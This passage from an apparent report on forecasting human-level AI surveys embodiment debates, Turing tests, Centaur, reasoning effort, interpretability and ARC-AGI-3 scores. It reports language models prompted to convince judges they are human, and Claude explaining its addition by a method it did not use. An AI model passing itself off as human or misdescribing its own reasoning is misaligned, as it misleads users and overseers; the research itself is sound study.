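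Language models have since learned to write essays and prove theorems from typed input, without having moved around anywhere, so Brooks was wrong to infer that engineers had to solve movement first. The models do depend on the results of evolution, as he could reply, because they are trained on text from people with bodies, but a forecaster can expect future models to have the same text. His inference that sensing and moving are the harder part has held up much better.

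Kremelberg, in *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, goes further than Brooks and asks for an artificial body as similar as possible to a human one. In the neuroscience Kremelberg cites, people use some of the same brain areas to understand language about an action as they do to interact with the world, and many abstract ideas seem to build on ideas about the body and its movement in space. These findings are about how humans came to think and do not rule out other routes to thinking. Kremelberg also allows that experience in a body may only be an efficient way to give symbols meaning. The article notes that some linguists and philosophers suggest happiness would be a different concept in a different body. If so, a machine with wheels could have concepts of its own, which favours Wang's view.

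Replying directly to Brooks, Wang (2008) points out in *Embodiment* that a laptop already has a body. Its keyboard and touchpad are sensors, its screen and speaker produce its actions, and the person typing is as real as the floor under a robot. He thinks the important difference is that people adjust to a program's limits and the physical world does not. A user learns to avoid contradicting an old-fashioned expert system or asking it about anything outside its subject, but a staircase does not change to suit a robot that needs more time to think. For Wang, a program counts as embodied if it accepts whatever input comes and adapts to its own experience, so a robot that always follows the same fixed plan would not qualify.

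Wang also accepts most of what Brooks's side says about the body's influence. In NARS, a word's meaning is the set of relations the system has experienced between it and other concepts. A copy of NARS that has only read about Garfield would connect the name with "cat", "lazy" and "comic strip". A copy with a camera would also connect it with orange stripes, so the name would mean somewhat different things to the two copies. Wang concludes that machines may never share all our concepts, but he doesn't count this against their intelligence, just as we don't question people's intelligence when they disagree about a word because they have lived differently.

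Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence, takes a position between them in *Post-Embodied AI* (2004). He thought a body was unnecessary in principle but so useful for teaching a young AI that it would be foolish to do without one. He gave the example of the word "in". Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense with over a million entries, defined 14 senses of the word, but Goertzel thought none of them quite captured what a child learns from thousands of toys in boxes. He also thought learning from the internet was circular, because a program needs common sense to understand text and would have to understand text to acquire common sense. Language models have largely overcome this problem by training on far more text than he had in mind. This weakens his practical case for a body, at least for knowledge that people write down.

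Neuroscientists disagree about this too. In interviews for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University said AI lacks embodiment and may struggle to generalise without it. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London partly believed that human-like general intelligence needs a physical body, but thought a realistic enough digital world might substitute for one. Neither offered a test that would decide between these opinions.

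### Questions about a life the machine has not lived

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that typed conversation is enough to expose a machine that has not lived a human life. He proposed questions about associations that people form without noticing. For some, people rate how good "Flugblogs" is as a name for a new breakfast cereal, or how good banana splits are as medicine. Their ratings tend to agree because they have eaten cereal and had sore throats. Other questions measure how much faster someone recognises the word "butter" after seeing "bread". The judge first tries the questions on a group of people, then checks whether a candidate's answers fit the pattern.

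French agreed with Wang that indistinguishability from humans is a test of human intelligence in particular, and he did not conclude that machines cannot be intelligent. He compared Turing's game to a test for flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. They decide that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so an aeroplane fails the test.

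French's claim that only a human life could supply the answers is more doubtful, since people also write about cereal and sore throats. He himself wrote in *Science* in 2012 that vast recordings of human life, and better methods for processing them, might bring the Turing test back within reach of machines. GPT-4.5's success with human judges does not settle the question. The judges did not have a set of French's questions with a table of typical human answers, and a machine that passes in ordinary conversation could still fail French's version of the test.

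### What people who have never seen know about colour

People born blind have human brains, so they presumably learn by the same principles as sighted people, but they have no visual experience. If behaviour depended closely on sensory experience, they would answer questions about appearance very differently from sighted people.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 congenitally blind adults and two groups of sighted adults, of 20 and 35 people, about the appearance of animals. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they mainly remembered remarks such as "elephants are grey". Their answers suggested that they had instead worked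 out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

In 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found a similar split within knowledge of colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but the two groups made much the same inferences about which things share a colour and why. Both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, because bananas get their colour naturally, road authorities choose the colour of stop signs for a purpose, and car buyers choose whatever colour they like.

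Blind people who know an object's colour may not use that knowledge as sighted people do. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill had participants judge how similar various fruits and vegetables were. They reported in 2007 that colour influenced the judgments of sighted people but not those of blind people, even blind people who knew the colours. French's questions are meant to find differences like this one, which could reveal that someone is blind even if they can pass an exam on the colours of vegetables.

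These studies weaken the claim that a mind has to sense something to understand it. They are weaker evidence about machines with no body, because the blind participants had touched animals, peeled bananas and felt the warmth of the sun. They do show that a system that processes information on human principles can learn much of what people usually learn through a sense it lacks, mainly through language and inference, although its unprompted associations still differ from those of sighted people.

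### What language models learn about the senses

Language models lack most of the experience that blind people have, and Qihui Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They asked models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how far people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste or smell, or by using the hands, feet, mouth or another part of the body. The procedure is close to French's rating game, except that the human answers were collected in advance.

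The models resembled people most on the scales unrelated to the senses, less on the sensory scales, and least on the movement scales. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales. The missing knowledge therefore seems to depend on missing inputs, as Wang's account predicts, but a machine can get some of it from pictures without having a human body.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's models of the same period. Newer systems have long since overtaken these, so the size of the gap may be out of date. The order of the three groups of scales will probably hold up better, because people write a lot about whether a thing is pleasant and very little about what their fingers do when they pick it up. The ratings also measure only what a system reports about a concept. A model could misjudge how much people associate a ladder with using their feet and still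 write correct safety instructions for one.

### Giving a machine a child's experience

The cleanest way to compare how two systems process information is to give both the same experience and see what each does with it. Nobody can do that with a whole human life, but Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues came closer than most in a 2024 *Science* paper. They used 61 hours of footage from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking life and yielded some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents.

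Vong and colleagues' model started with no knowledge of words or objects. It learned to give similar internal codes to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different codes to those that did not. They then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's own recordings. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a much larger model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%. Vong's model scored only about 35% on pictures of 64 kinds of object taken from outside the recordings.

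The result shows that a general learning method can extract the meanings of some common nouns from a small sample of what one child saw and heard, but not that the child learned them that way. He could turn his head, crawl to the ball and throw it, while the model received a fixed recording of the results. A two-year-old can also do much more with the word "ball" than pick out the matching picture from four.

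The difference in experience is far greater for large language models. A child has heard at most about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many as the child has heard.

The annual BabyLM Challenge tests what models can learn from an amount of language closer to what a person encounters. Its two main divisions limit training to 10 million and 100 million words. On the organisers' tests in 2023, the winning entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests check whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Models therefore seem able to learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. We can't conclude the same about broad knowledge or long chains of reasoning, because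 the winners were too small to attempt them.

In the 2024 round, organisers also let entrants use images alongside text, but no entry in that division beat the organisers' own baseline models. The methods may simply have been poor. However, blind children also learn to talk, with fairly modest delays, so sight is unlikely to explain how children learn language from so few words. The other possible explanations are touch and movement, conversation with responsive adults, and whatever evolution has built into the brain. Only the first two are kinds of experience. If the explanation is mostly evolution, giving a language model a child's experiences would not make it learn as efficiently as a child, and the two would differ in how they process information as well as in their experience.

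### Different inputs, similar results

Some researchers expect differences in experience to matter less as models improve. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that capable neural networks are converging on the same internal representation of the world, whatever data they train on. On this view, because a photograph of a harbour and a paragraph about it both reflect the same harbour, a model that gets good at predicting either photographs or text should end up representing the harbour.

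Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that an image model treated as most similar, then checked whether a language model treated the matching captions as similar too. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement. Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that pictures and text can each hold information the other cannot, since no caption conveys everything about seeing a total eclipse and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech.

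Later tests have extended the claim and narrowed it. In 2025 Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris showed that software could translate one text model's internal codes into another's without learning from any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two had nothing in common. But all of those models had learned from text, so the result is little evidence about whether bodies matter. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić reported that the usual measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, the evidence for a shared overall structure mostly disappeared, but image and language models still matched to a significant extent in which things they placed close together.

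This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the two NARS copies. Systems converge where their evidence overlaps, and text and images overlap a good deal on which things belong together. So far the research has mostly compared language models with vision models, and Huh and colleagues noted that robotics had not yet settled on a standard way to represent the world. Convergence also concerns only what systems end up representing. Two systems could learn by quite different principles and still represent dogs in the same way, so convergence would make machines behave more like us without helping them meet Wang's criterion.

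### Which behaviour needs a human body

The effect of the body ranges from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Dependence on a human body |
|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or correcting a program | Very little, because text and feedback from a computer supply most of the evidence. |
| Explaining why stop signs are red | Little. Blind people explain colour much as sighted people do. |
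| Rating or grouping things as people typically do | Moderate. Blind people differ in some of their associations, and language models differ most on movement. |
| Giving a truthful account of one's own childhood | Complete. A machine that passes for human has to invent one. |
| Finding a key in a coat pocket | Great for the senses involved, but a non-human hand might do. |

Touch is the clearest case of experience that machines still lack. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025). In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks expects none of today's humanoid robots to become dexterous, despite the vast sums investors are spending to train them. Many companies train their robots on videos of people at work, but Brooks objects that video leaves out the touch and force that guide a hand (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). He adds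 that AI succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had already found good ways to prepare that data.

Others in the industry are far more optimistic. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. A forecast of human-level AI that includes physical work depends heavily on which of them is right. But it need not depend on human-like hands, since machines such as the dishwasher do physical work without them.

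Many forecasters count only non-physical work to avoid this dispute, but some of that work still draws on bodily experience. A brand consultant who names breakfast cereals has to answer questions like French's. A nurse on a telephone helpline has to work out what a caller means by a "tight" chest, and a furniture designer has to know when a chair will hurt. The studies of blind people suggest that much of this knowledge can come through language. An employer can also check whether the cereal sells, or whether the nurse sends the right callers to hospital, without asking where the knowledge came from.

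Excluding physical tasks changes the imitation criterion much less than it seems to. French's questions are asked in text, so a machine's answers can still reveal that it is not human. The restriction makes no difference to Wang's criterion, because a program on a laptop could meet that criterion before learning any job. Brooks in 1990 would have objected that the restriction leaves out the activity from which intelligence develops.

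A forecaster who excludes physical work should therefore say whether the exclusion covers only tasks that require movement, or also tasks that people learn by moving and feeling. The helpline nurse's work would be excluded only under the broader definition, because she does it by talking but learned part of it by feeling patients' pulses on a ward.

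## Whether current AI systems reach human behaviour by human-like processing

Several language models can now pass for people in short typed conversations, which are among the easier settings for a machine to match human behaviour because they require no physical action. Researchers have also looked for signs that these models process information as people do, by comparing their mistakes, thinking times and internal states with those of humans.

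### Turing tests of language models

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the best-known recent test, whose results were first released in 2025. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games with 205 online workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

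In the basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told a model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it useful background, such as recent news. In some games, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot an obvious machine. The table shows how often judges took each machine for the person. If judges could not tell them apart, the figure would be about 50%.

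| Machine | 5 minutes, basic prompt | 5 minutes, persona | 15 minutes, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ELIZA (no prompt) | 23% | – | 17% |

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, but they accept that the models could not easily work out for themselves what would seem human.

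Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more than the 50% expected if it had behaved exactly as the human witnesses did. They must therefore have noticed some difference and misread it as a sign of humanity. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that the human witnesses might have done just as well if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old.

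The judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who picked a witness as human because it did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how human a system seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the game in Finnish. They expected the machine to do worse, because models train on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They described the game to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own prompt, instead of inventing a persona themselves. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgments based on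 language were wrong more often than right.

Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This rule is lenient with only 36 judges, because the data are also compatible with a true accuracy of about two-thirds. The choice of judges also matters. Segersven and Henttonen recall an earlier game among rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen's lay judges, by contrast, did particularly badly when they asked about human experiences.

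### Differences that judges miss

When a judge cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, the answers may be alike, or they may differ in ways the judge overlooks. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories in which somebody lies, speaks ironically or misunderstands. More than 3,800 people, as well as the GPT models, then judged pairs of answers about the same story, one from a human and one from a machine.

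When people tried to pick the human answer over a model's, their sensitivity was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5, where 0 means guessing. Yet a simple statistical classifier using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. GPT-5 was also far better than people at picking the human answer, with a sensitivity of about 2.

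GPT-5's answers were therefore easier to mistake for a person's but still different. The distinguishing features were mostly stylistic. GPT-5 used more punctuation, repeated itself more and made fewer typing errors. These features do not show whether it works out a character's motives as a reader does. They do matter for forecasts that use the imitation criterion, because a machine could pass as human with human judges years before it did so with a classifier. The classifier might also mistake a person who proofreads carefully for a machine.

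Both the Turing tests and the classifier bear only on Marr's computational level.

### Comparing mistakes when scores are equal

Suppose a person and a machine each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are right on a given question is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They should therefore agree (both right or both wrong) on 82 questions. An observed agreement of 0.82 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would produce.

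Robert Geirhos and colleagues turned this into a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the expected agreement, and divides by the largest excess that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

| Mistakes in common, out of ten each | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
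| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to convolutional networks, the standard image-recognition programs of the 2010s. Networks of different designs made very similar mistakes, but the overlap between their mistakes and people's was little above chance. In one experiment with 160 images resembling line drawings, networks that scored higher on the standard ImageNet benchmark were no more consistent with people.

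*Beyond accuracy* treats a κ of zero as a sign of independent strategies and a positive κ as a sign of similar ones, but neither inference is certain. Two students can use the same method and make different mistakes because they revised different chapters. Two students with different methods can both fail on questions with blurred diagrams. Error consistency is computed from outputs, but it gives some evidence about the algorithmic level. That evidence is best when the two solvers have had similar training and the questions are about equally hard.

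Later models have come closer to people. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that the best networks recognised most kinds of distorted image as well as people did, but still made different mistakes. Training on ten to a thousand times as many images often narrowed this difference. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos used image-generating models to classify images, and the models' mistakes matched people's better than those of any earlier model. More data and a different training task made the models' errors more like people's, although nobody had set out to copy human vision.

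### Centaur, a model fitted to human choices

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to reproduce human behaviour in experiments. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary language. The experiments included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything earlier in the session. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

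Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person went on to make, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the experiments. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also handled some tasks that differed from its training data. It was trained on a task about spaceships looking for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well when the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets. It did better than the original Llama on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training. In one study, people had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur predicted the human moves 64% of the time and the artificial ones only 35%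 of the time. The people in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial player.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could help predict people's response times and brain activity. People usually respond more slowly when their options are evenly balanced, and statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for the original Llama. Centaur's internal states also predicted brain scans of 94 people doing the treasure task better than the original Llama's did, even though Centaur had not been trained on brain data. In a separate test with five people reading sentences, the improvement was barely significant.

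Only the brain scans in this evidence allow a comparison of internal states, so they bear on the algorithmic level and perhaps slightly on the implementational one. But predicting brain activity well shows only that information related to that activity is present somewhere in Centaur, not that Centaur processes information as the brain does.

### Centaur's critics

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the experiments that Binz and colleagues had chosen. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and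 psychologists regard this limit as a basic fact about human memory. A system without this limit must store information differently from people, even if it accurately predicts their choices in the spaceship task.

Nai Ding and Wei Liu of Zhejiang University doubted that Centaur used the instructions at all. They replaced the task with the instruction "Please choose option A", according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*. A person would have chosen A every time, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that people had given to the original question. Ding compares it to a student who has learned to guess exam answers from patterns in past papers.

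The test does expose a shortcut, though perhaps a less serious one than it seems. Centaur predicts each choice from a transcript that includes the participant's earlier choices. If the transcript shows that a participant who was told to choose A has ignored the instruction thirty times in a row, the best prediction is that they will ignore it again. A fairer test would start with an empty transcript.

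*Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the collection of experiments is valuable but disputes that the model helps explain the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Binz and colleagues mostly compare outputs, and so assume without argument that a system that behaves like a mind works like one. It also points out that artificial neural networks differ fundamentally from those in the brain.

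Binz and colleagues had partly anticipated this complaint. In the original article they called turning Centaur into a theory of cognition "the next step" and suggested examining its internal states to learn how it represents knowledge. They also reported a case study that inadvertently supports the critics. People had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. With Centaur's help, Binz and colleagues found a one-line formula that combines two rules of thumb, counting the favourable ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. The formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion adjustable numbers, so the fit alone is not enough to tell which of them, if either, resembles how people choose.

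Centaur is good evidence that a machine can match human choices at the computational level across many tasks, but much weaker evidence about the principles behind those choices. Because it learned to imitate people from records of their choices, its success also shows little about what an AI would do if it learned from its own experience.

### Whether the same problems take longer

Besides comparing answers, researchers can compare how much effort models and people put into a problem. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in those steps gives a measure of effort. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared these token counts with human response times on seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Models used more tokens on problems that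 took people longer, and the kinds of problem that were slowest for people generally required the most tokens.

Other researchers have found similar links in other tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined problems in which people choose the better explanation. Question length was strongly correlated with people's response times (r = 0.67), since longer questions take longer to read. The correlation between the thinking effort of the model GPT-OSS-120B and people's response times remained highly significant after the researchers removed the effect of length. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) examined whether harder dilemmas about which online posts to remove demand more effort from both people and models.

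Such a correlation does not show that people and models take the same steps. If one clerk sorts invoices by inserting each into its place and another deals them into piles by month, both will take longer over a taller stack. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* states that the correlations establish no connection between human and machine reasoning at the algorithmic level. Critics of de Varda and colleagues raised the same doubt. The team replied that the match is an empirical fact that still needs explaining, and that the length of a model's written steps can track the effort of human thought even if those steps do not faithfully record the model's reasoning.

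Two later papers suggest that the match comes more from the problems themselves than from a shared way of managing effort. Users can partly control how much effort most reasoning models make, but *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing the reasoning budget did not change how well a model's effort matched people's. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes recognising that a problem is hard from deciding how long to work on it, and concludes that people disengage where models carry on. This difference matters under Wang's criterion, which includes dividing limited resources among competing demands in intelligence. For example, a student might skip an impossible exam question to save time for the next one, and a longer chain of reasoning does not reproduce that behaviour.

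### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can inspect a language model's internal states directly, but they can inspect a living brain's only crudely. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret, traced which features influenced which others, and checked some of the results by suppressing features to see whether the output changed.

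Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total, while the other determined that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, Claude instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human text, and learned to do the addition itself by being trained to predict the right number.

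This is direct evidence at the algorithmic level that Claude adds differently from someone adding in columns on paper. It is less clear how much Claude differs from someone doing mental arithmetic. Psychologists such as Stanislas Dehaene have argued that people have an approximate sense of quantity as well as memorised number facts, and anyone who rejects 85 as "too small" is using something like Claude's first path.

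People also often give wrong accounts of their own methods. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Some self-reports may still be more accurate than others. When Zhao and colleagues asked their judges to explain each verdict, GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its decisions. People were worse than GPT-5 at finding the features that revealed the machine, but comparatively better at reporting which features they had relied on.

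The Anthropic study also found processing that looks more human-like. Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit", and then built the line to reach that word, a technique many human poets would recognise. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in another suitable word. But Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody yet knows whether the addition example or the rhyming example is more typical of how the model works.

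In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure in a language model that resembles a global workspace. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in his global workspace theory that the mind consists of many specialised processes running in parallel, and that a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. For example, if someone hears a siren while driving and chatting, it may immediately affect their steering, conversation and memory of the street.

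A finding like this is closer to what Wang asks for than any score for matching human behaviour, because it concerns how a system organises its processing. Its weight as evidence depends on whether Baars was right about people, which neuroscientists still dispute. Even if he was, a model could have a workspace and still differ from people in other ways, such as not adapting in the way Wang requires.

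### Learning an unfamiliar game

Most of these comparisons concern systems that have finished learning, but ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, released it in March 2026 as a set of small video games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players must work out for themselves what the controls do, which object they control and how to win. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 for official evaluations and 55 for a competition.

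The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides a player's actions into exploration, which reveals how the game works, and execution, which carries out a plan. The score counts both. As *VISTA* (2026) sets it out, the score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h / a)²),

where a is the machine's number of actions and h is the upper-median number for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. A level that the machine does not complete scores zero. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A made-up game with three levels shows the effect.

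| Level | Weight | Human actions | Machine's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 32 | 1.15 (capped) |

The machine's score for the game is (1 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15) / 6 = 0.825, or 82.5%. If it had got stuck on level 3, it would have scored 25%. A further rule caps the total at the weighted share of levels completed, so no game can score more than 100%. Because of the square, a machine that takes twice as many actions as people on a level gets a quarter of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this heavily penalises unguided exploration.

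### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026. On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can still see of earlier events.

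The 62.7% is from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and which ARC Prize treats as the fair comparison. The 99.9% is from its Provider Adapter harness, which lets the model use OpenAI-designed features to manage what stays in its context window during a long game. If a harness sent every screen in full, 500 moves would produce about two million values (500 × 4,096 cells). A player who forgets what a blue square did on level 1 has to use more actions to find out again, and the square in the formula increases the penalty for those actions. Better record-keeping therefore probably explains much of the gap, though we can't confirm this from the two totals alone.

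OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The Next Web objected in a headline that the number "came from a harness, not the model". This need not matter if the criterion is capability, although Hendrycks and colleagues might see the harness's features as another way of masking a missing memory. If the criterion is information processing, a forecaster has to decide what counts as the system. A person's memory of the last ten minutes is part of the person, so there is a case for including the software that does the same job for Astra. But then the human-like part of the processing, if there is one, may lie partly in code that engineers wrote by hand.

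The way a harness presents the game also affects how well a model plays. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". Human players see coloured shapes, and a person given each screen as a list of 4,096 numbers would probably explore badly too, even though their reasoning was no worse.

### What counting actions can show

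*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that the new score would allow the first formal comparison of human and AI "action efficiency (i.e., learning efficiency)". Action efficiency is not quite the same as learning efficiency, because the score counts moves in the game but not the computation between them. A machine that considers ten thousand possibilities before each move can get the same score as a child who tries something after a glance at the screen. The score also leaves out what the player knew beforehand, which Chollet's own definition of intelligence includes, so practice on similar games could still raise a score, as it could with the original ARC puzzles.

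ARC-AGI-3 thus measures more revealing behaviour. It belongs mainly at Marr's computational level, because it sets a problem, working out an unknown game in few moves, and records how well the system solves it. A high score also rules out some algorithms, since trying every sequence of buttons or looking up answers to other games would score almost nothing. Many algorithms are still possible, and the same formula scores them all. For example, *Schema* describes an agent that infers a program to represent each game's rules, and *VISTA* describes a harness that has a model reason about the game visually.

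Researchers could learn more about processing from the record of moves than from the total. They could check whether people and machines try the same experiments first, abandon the same wrong theories, and get slowed down on the same levels, much as error consistency compares the mistakes behind equal scores. Close agreement would be useful evidence of similarity at the algorithmic level. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because a machine that has never pushed a real box might reasonably try different experiments first.

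## How far the choice of criterion moves the date

Evidence about today's systems doesn't show how many years might separate a machine that can do what people do from one that processes information as people do. Surveys of AI researchers can't easily provide an estimate either, because nearly all define human-level AI by what it can do, and their dates differ for many reasons besides the definition.

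### Twenty years of questions

The oldest results in the table below come from a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers never published the answers, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes some of them alongside its own survey. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers working towards general-purpose AI. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken at the Winter Intelligence conference.

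AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main results.

The other 2026 figures come from three sources. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll by Cybernews, a technology news site.

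Unless otherwise noted in the table, the last column lists the year by which the respondents as a group thought the event had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Event | Criterion | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | Unclear | 123 | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
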